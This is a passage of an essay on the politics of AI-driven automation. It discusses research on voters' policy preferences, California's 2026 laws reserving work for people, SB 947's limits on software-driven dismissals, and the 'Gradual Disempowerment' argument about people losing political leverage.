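Surveys that consider workers' actual risk also give little support to the idea that workers choose policies simply out of self-interest. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between compensating people who lose from technology and "protectionist" policies that prevent the change. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's summary, *Technological risk and policy preferences*, workers whose jobs were objectively at greater risk did not want more of either. Most workers were optimistic about new technology at work. The researchers suggest that people may not see redistribution as an answer to automation because politicians have rarely presented it as one.

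Opinions may depend on prices as well as jobs. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Telling people about the costs and benefits of automation, especially lower prices, changed how fair they thought it was for a firm to automate, but hardly changed their policy preferences. These findings are discouraging for a union that hopes to win over customers by pointing to lost jobs, since the same customers may be benefiting from the lower prices.

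### Can politicians make AI an issue?

Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned people to read one of three invented political speeches about AI and automation, or no speech. The optimistic speech promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and worse conditions, and the third combined the two. The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with people who read no speech.

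| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

An increase of 6.7 points is substantial when nearly two thirds of people already want intervention. But all three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. The pessimistic speech made people more worried about jobs without making them agree on what to do.

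The speeches also did little to get people to act. Reading the optimistic or the balanced one made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties have been slow to take up the subject. They also cite research by Borwein and others in which automation and AI, unlike offshoring, did not push voters towards candidates who promised to protect workers.

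It is unclear whether AI will divide voters by party. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the speeches reduced polarisation because they had the most effect on people who initially disagreed with them. But *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Borwein and others in which North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divisions. Borwein and colleagues warn that politicians could easily exploit this. If they did, a worker's party might predict her opinion of AI better than her job does.

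### Rules that keep tasks for people

In September 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several laws that reserve work for people. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists four of them, and *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), a republished announcement from the governor's office, adds the last:

- California State University cannot replace its faculty with AI.
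- Employees and contractors in public schools must be people.
- Businesses must provide a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of a request.
- Licensed professionals must remain the decision-makers in patient care.
- Lawyers cannot hand core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI.

Such laws can appeal to people whose own jobs are safe. A customer who has spent half an hour arguing with a chatbot has a reason to support the 15-minute rule, and a patient may want a doctor to make the decisions.

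These rules don't all give workers the same leverage. The rule on patient care requires a licence that few people have, so a hospital cannot quickly replace a doctor who asks for more pay. The customer service rule requires only a person, so it may save jobs, but it does little for the pay of any one agent if many people could answer the calls.

How well a rule protects workers also depends on how much work it leaves them. Suppose ten doctors write reports that take 30 minutes each, and then AI starts writing the drafts. If the law requires a doctor's approval, which takes three minutes, one doctor can approve as many reports as all ten used to write. Unless the number of reports grows, the rule protects only one of the ten jobs, and the doctor who keeps it competes with nine former colleagues who have the same licence. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, five of the ten keep their jobs.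 A hospital could therefore comply with the rule and still weaken its doctors' bargaining position by making each check as short as possible.

The rule for lawyers is stricter because it keeps AI from doing the task at all. Unlike the supervision rule that took away the paralegals' work in Gans's example, a ban on AI-written briefs should preserve the drafting that junior lawyers do, and with it their practice. However, clients lose the savings even when AI would have written a good brief.

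### California's law on dismissals

Some employers use software to evaluate their workers. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans. When other cars cut in front of the vans, the system counted this against the drivers, and some of them lost a bonus. Another company's software uses staff surveys and personnel data to predict which groups of workers are likely to unionise.

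Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It applies to private employers and to state and local government. The text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), covers software that uses AI or statistics to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgement. Its main terms are:

- An employer cannot rely solely on such software to discipline or dismiss someone.
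- If the employer relies on it primarily, a person must corroborate the decision with other information or with the data behind the software's output. If that person can't, or finds the output wrong or misleading, the employer cannot use it.
- The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software, and describe the data about her if she asks.
- An employer cannot use the software to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punish them for it.

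The last term matters for bargaining power because the right to organise is one of those legal rights. A firm that used software to identify likely union supporters and then dismissed them would break this law as well as older ones.

The penalty is only $500 per violation, but the state can also ask a court for punitive damages and lawyers' fees. Once the state has shown that an employer used the software to make the decision, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the software. This helps employees, who can rarely see how their employers made a decision. Still, a manager who looks at a low score and then skims the personnel file could say that she relied mostly on the file.

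### What the bill lost on the way

In October 2025 Newsom had vetoed a similar bill. According to HR Dive, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered even innocuous tools. The new bill began as a broad one too, and the legislature narrowed it:

| | Draft in April 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| When a person must review the decision | Whenever software assists with it | When the employer relies primarily on software |
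| Use of personal data to set pay | Banned, with exceptions | No limit |
| Who can sue | Workers and the state | The state |

The pay rule would probably have increased workers' bargaining power the most. The bill's author gave the example of Shiftkey, an app nurses use to find shifts. He said it tracks how often a nurse accepts shifts and how quickly she responds, to offer the lowest wage she is likely to accept. In the bargaining formula, that wage is close to her outside option, so the app's owner and the hospital would keep nearly all the surplus. Opponents replied that the rule was vague and might stop employers from rewarding their best performers.

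The final law also leaves out Uber and Lyft drivers, who are independent contractors and can lose their income when the company deactivates their accounts. Both companies had opposed the bill, arguing that it would make rides less safe and conflict with a 2025 law that lets drivers bargain collectively over deactivations.

### Who was for it and who was against?

The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters sponsored the law. Its other supporters in April included unions of teachers, university faculty, firefighters and school staff, along with privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, which included retailers, farmers and technology companies. Cities and counties also opposed it because they are employers. They said nobody had given them examples of local governments misusing such software.

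The supporters in this coalition were organised or cared about surveillance and privacy. The coalition does not seem to have formed because AI was taking over its members' tasks. Firefighters are not among the workers most threatened by generative AI, and most exposed office workers in the private sector have no union.

Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that unions asked Newsom to sign nine AI bills and told him that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven. The Federation says that polls show strong support for these policies among workers of all parties. That may well be true, but workers presumably also opposed being fired by software in 2025, when he vetoed the earlier bill, so popularity alone had not been enough to get it signed.

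Opponents still consider the law too broad. In *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), the California Farm Bureau complains that the law regulates low-risk uses and adds legal risk. Some earlier objections, about private lawsuits and software that only assists with a decision, no longer apply. The cost of the remaining duties will depend largely on how courts interpret "primarily".

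The law won't stop a firm from replacing people with AI. If the accountant's employer gives her work to software, it isn't using software to judge her, so it can dismiss her as before. A separate law that Newsom signed the same day requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, but it doesn't forbid the layoff.

Senate Bill 947 may give unions some indirect leverage. A union contract can waive its rules if the waiver is explicit and the contract protects workers from management by algorithm. An employer that finds the rules a nuisance may offer something in return for the waiver. Non-union workers keep the protections but have no waiver to trade.

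### If governments no longer need workers

Voting for AI regulation achieves less if governments have little reason to care what voters want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. Companies serve people's interests partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives people influence, because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

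If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments have a reason to use it, and those that refuse may fall behind. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies loses less by neglecting everyone else. The companies can also spend their wealth on changing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become irreversible, even though no one intended it.

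The argument resembles the bargaining formula. A government that can run its offices and collect revenue without most citizens has a better outside option, like a firm that can serve its clients without the accountant. But the argument is about AI replacing nearly all human work. Under partial automation, people who do bottleneck tasks can still stop a port or a hospital by striking. Political leverage might then shift to a few essential groups instead of disappearing, and people outside those groups could lose influence long before automation is complete.

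A little evidence so far links automation to political influence. Balcázar found that robots had small effects on union membership and votes in Congress, but those robots replaced only a small part of human labour.

Critics can reply that people without jobs already have political power. Pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. However, pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work, and their children would also object if the state stopped paying. Votes can help protect people who don't work, but the example of pensioners doesn't show that votes would be enough if hardly anyone worked.

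Oil-rich countries are a closer comparison, because their governments can live on revenue that needs few workers. Many of them are autocracies, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Norway has stayed a democracy, but it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil. These cases suggest that it is better to establish rights and public claims on the new wealth before the government stops needing people's labour. Norway put much of its oil money into a public fund, and a country could do something similar with income from AI.

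Another reply is that AI could give ordinary people more power if it reliably does what they ask. It could read every bill for them, expose officials who lie, or help a small tenants' group argue as well as a large company. This might make up for some of the leverage they lose as workers. But companies and governments would have AI too, and probably more of it. Good advice is also of limited use to people who can't pressure the other side to act.

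Voters might also foresee losing their leverage and act while employers and governments still need them, as the West Coast dockworkers did when they accepted machinery in exchange for payment. That depends partly on whether voters notice the threat. If partial automation mostly means smaller raises, and warnings about jobs rarely change people's politics, many voters could lose leverage for years without asking for anything in return.
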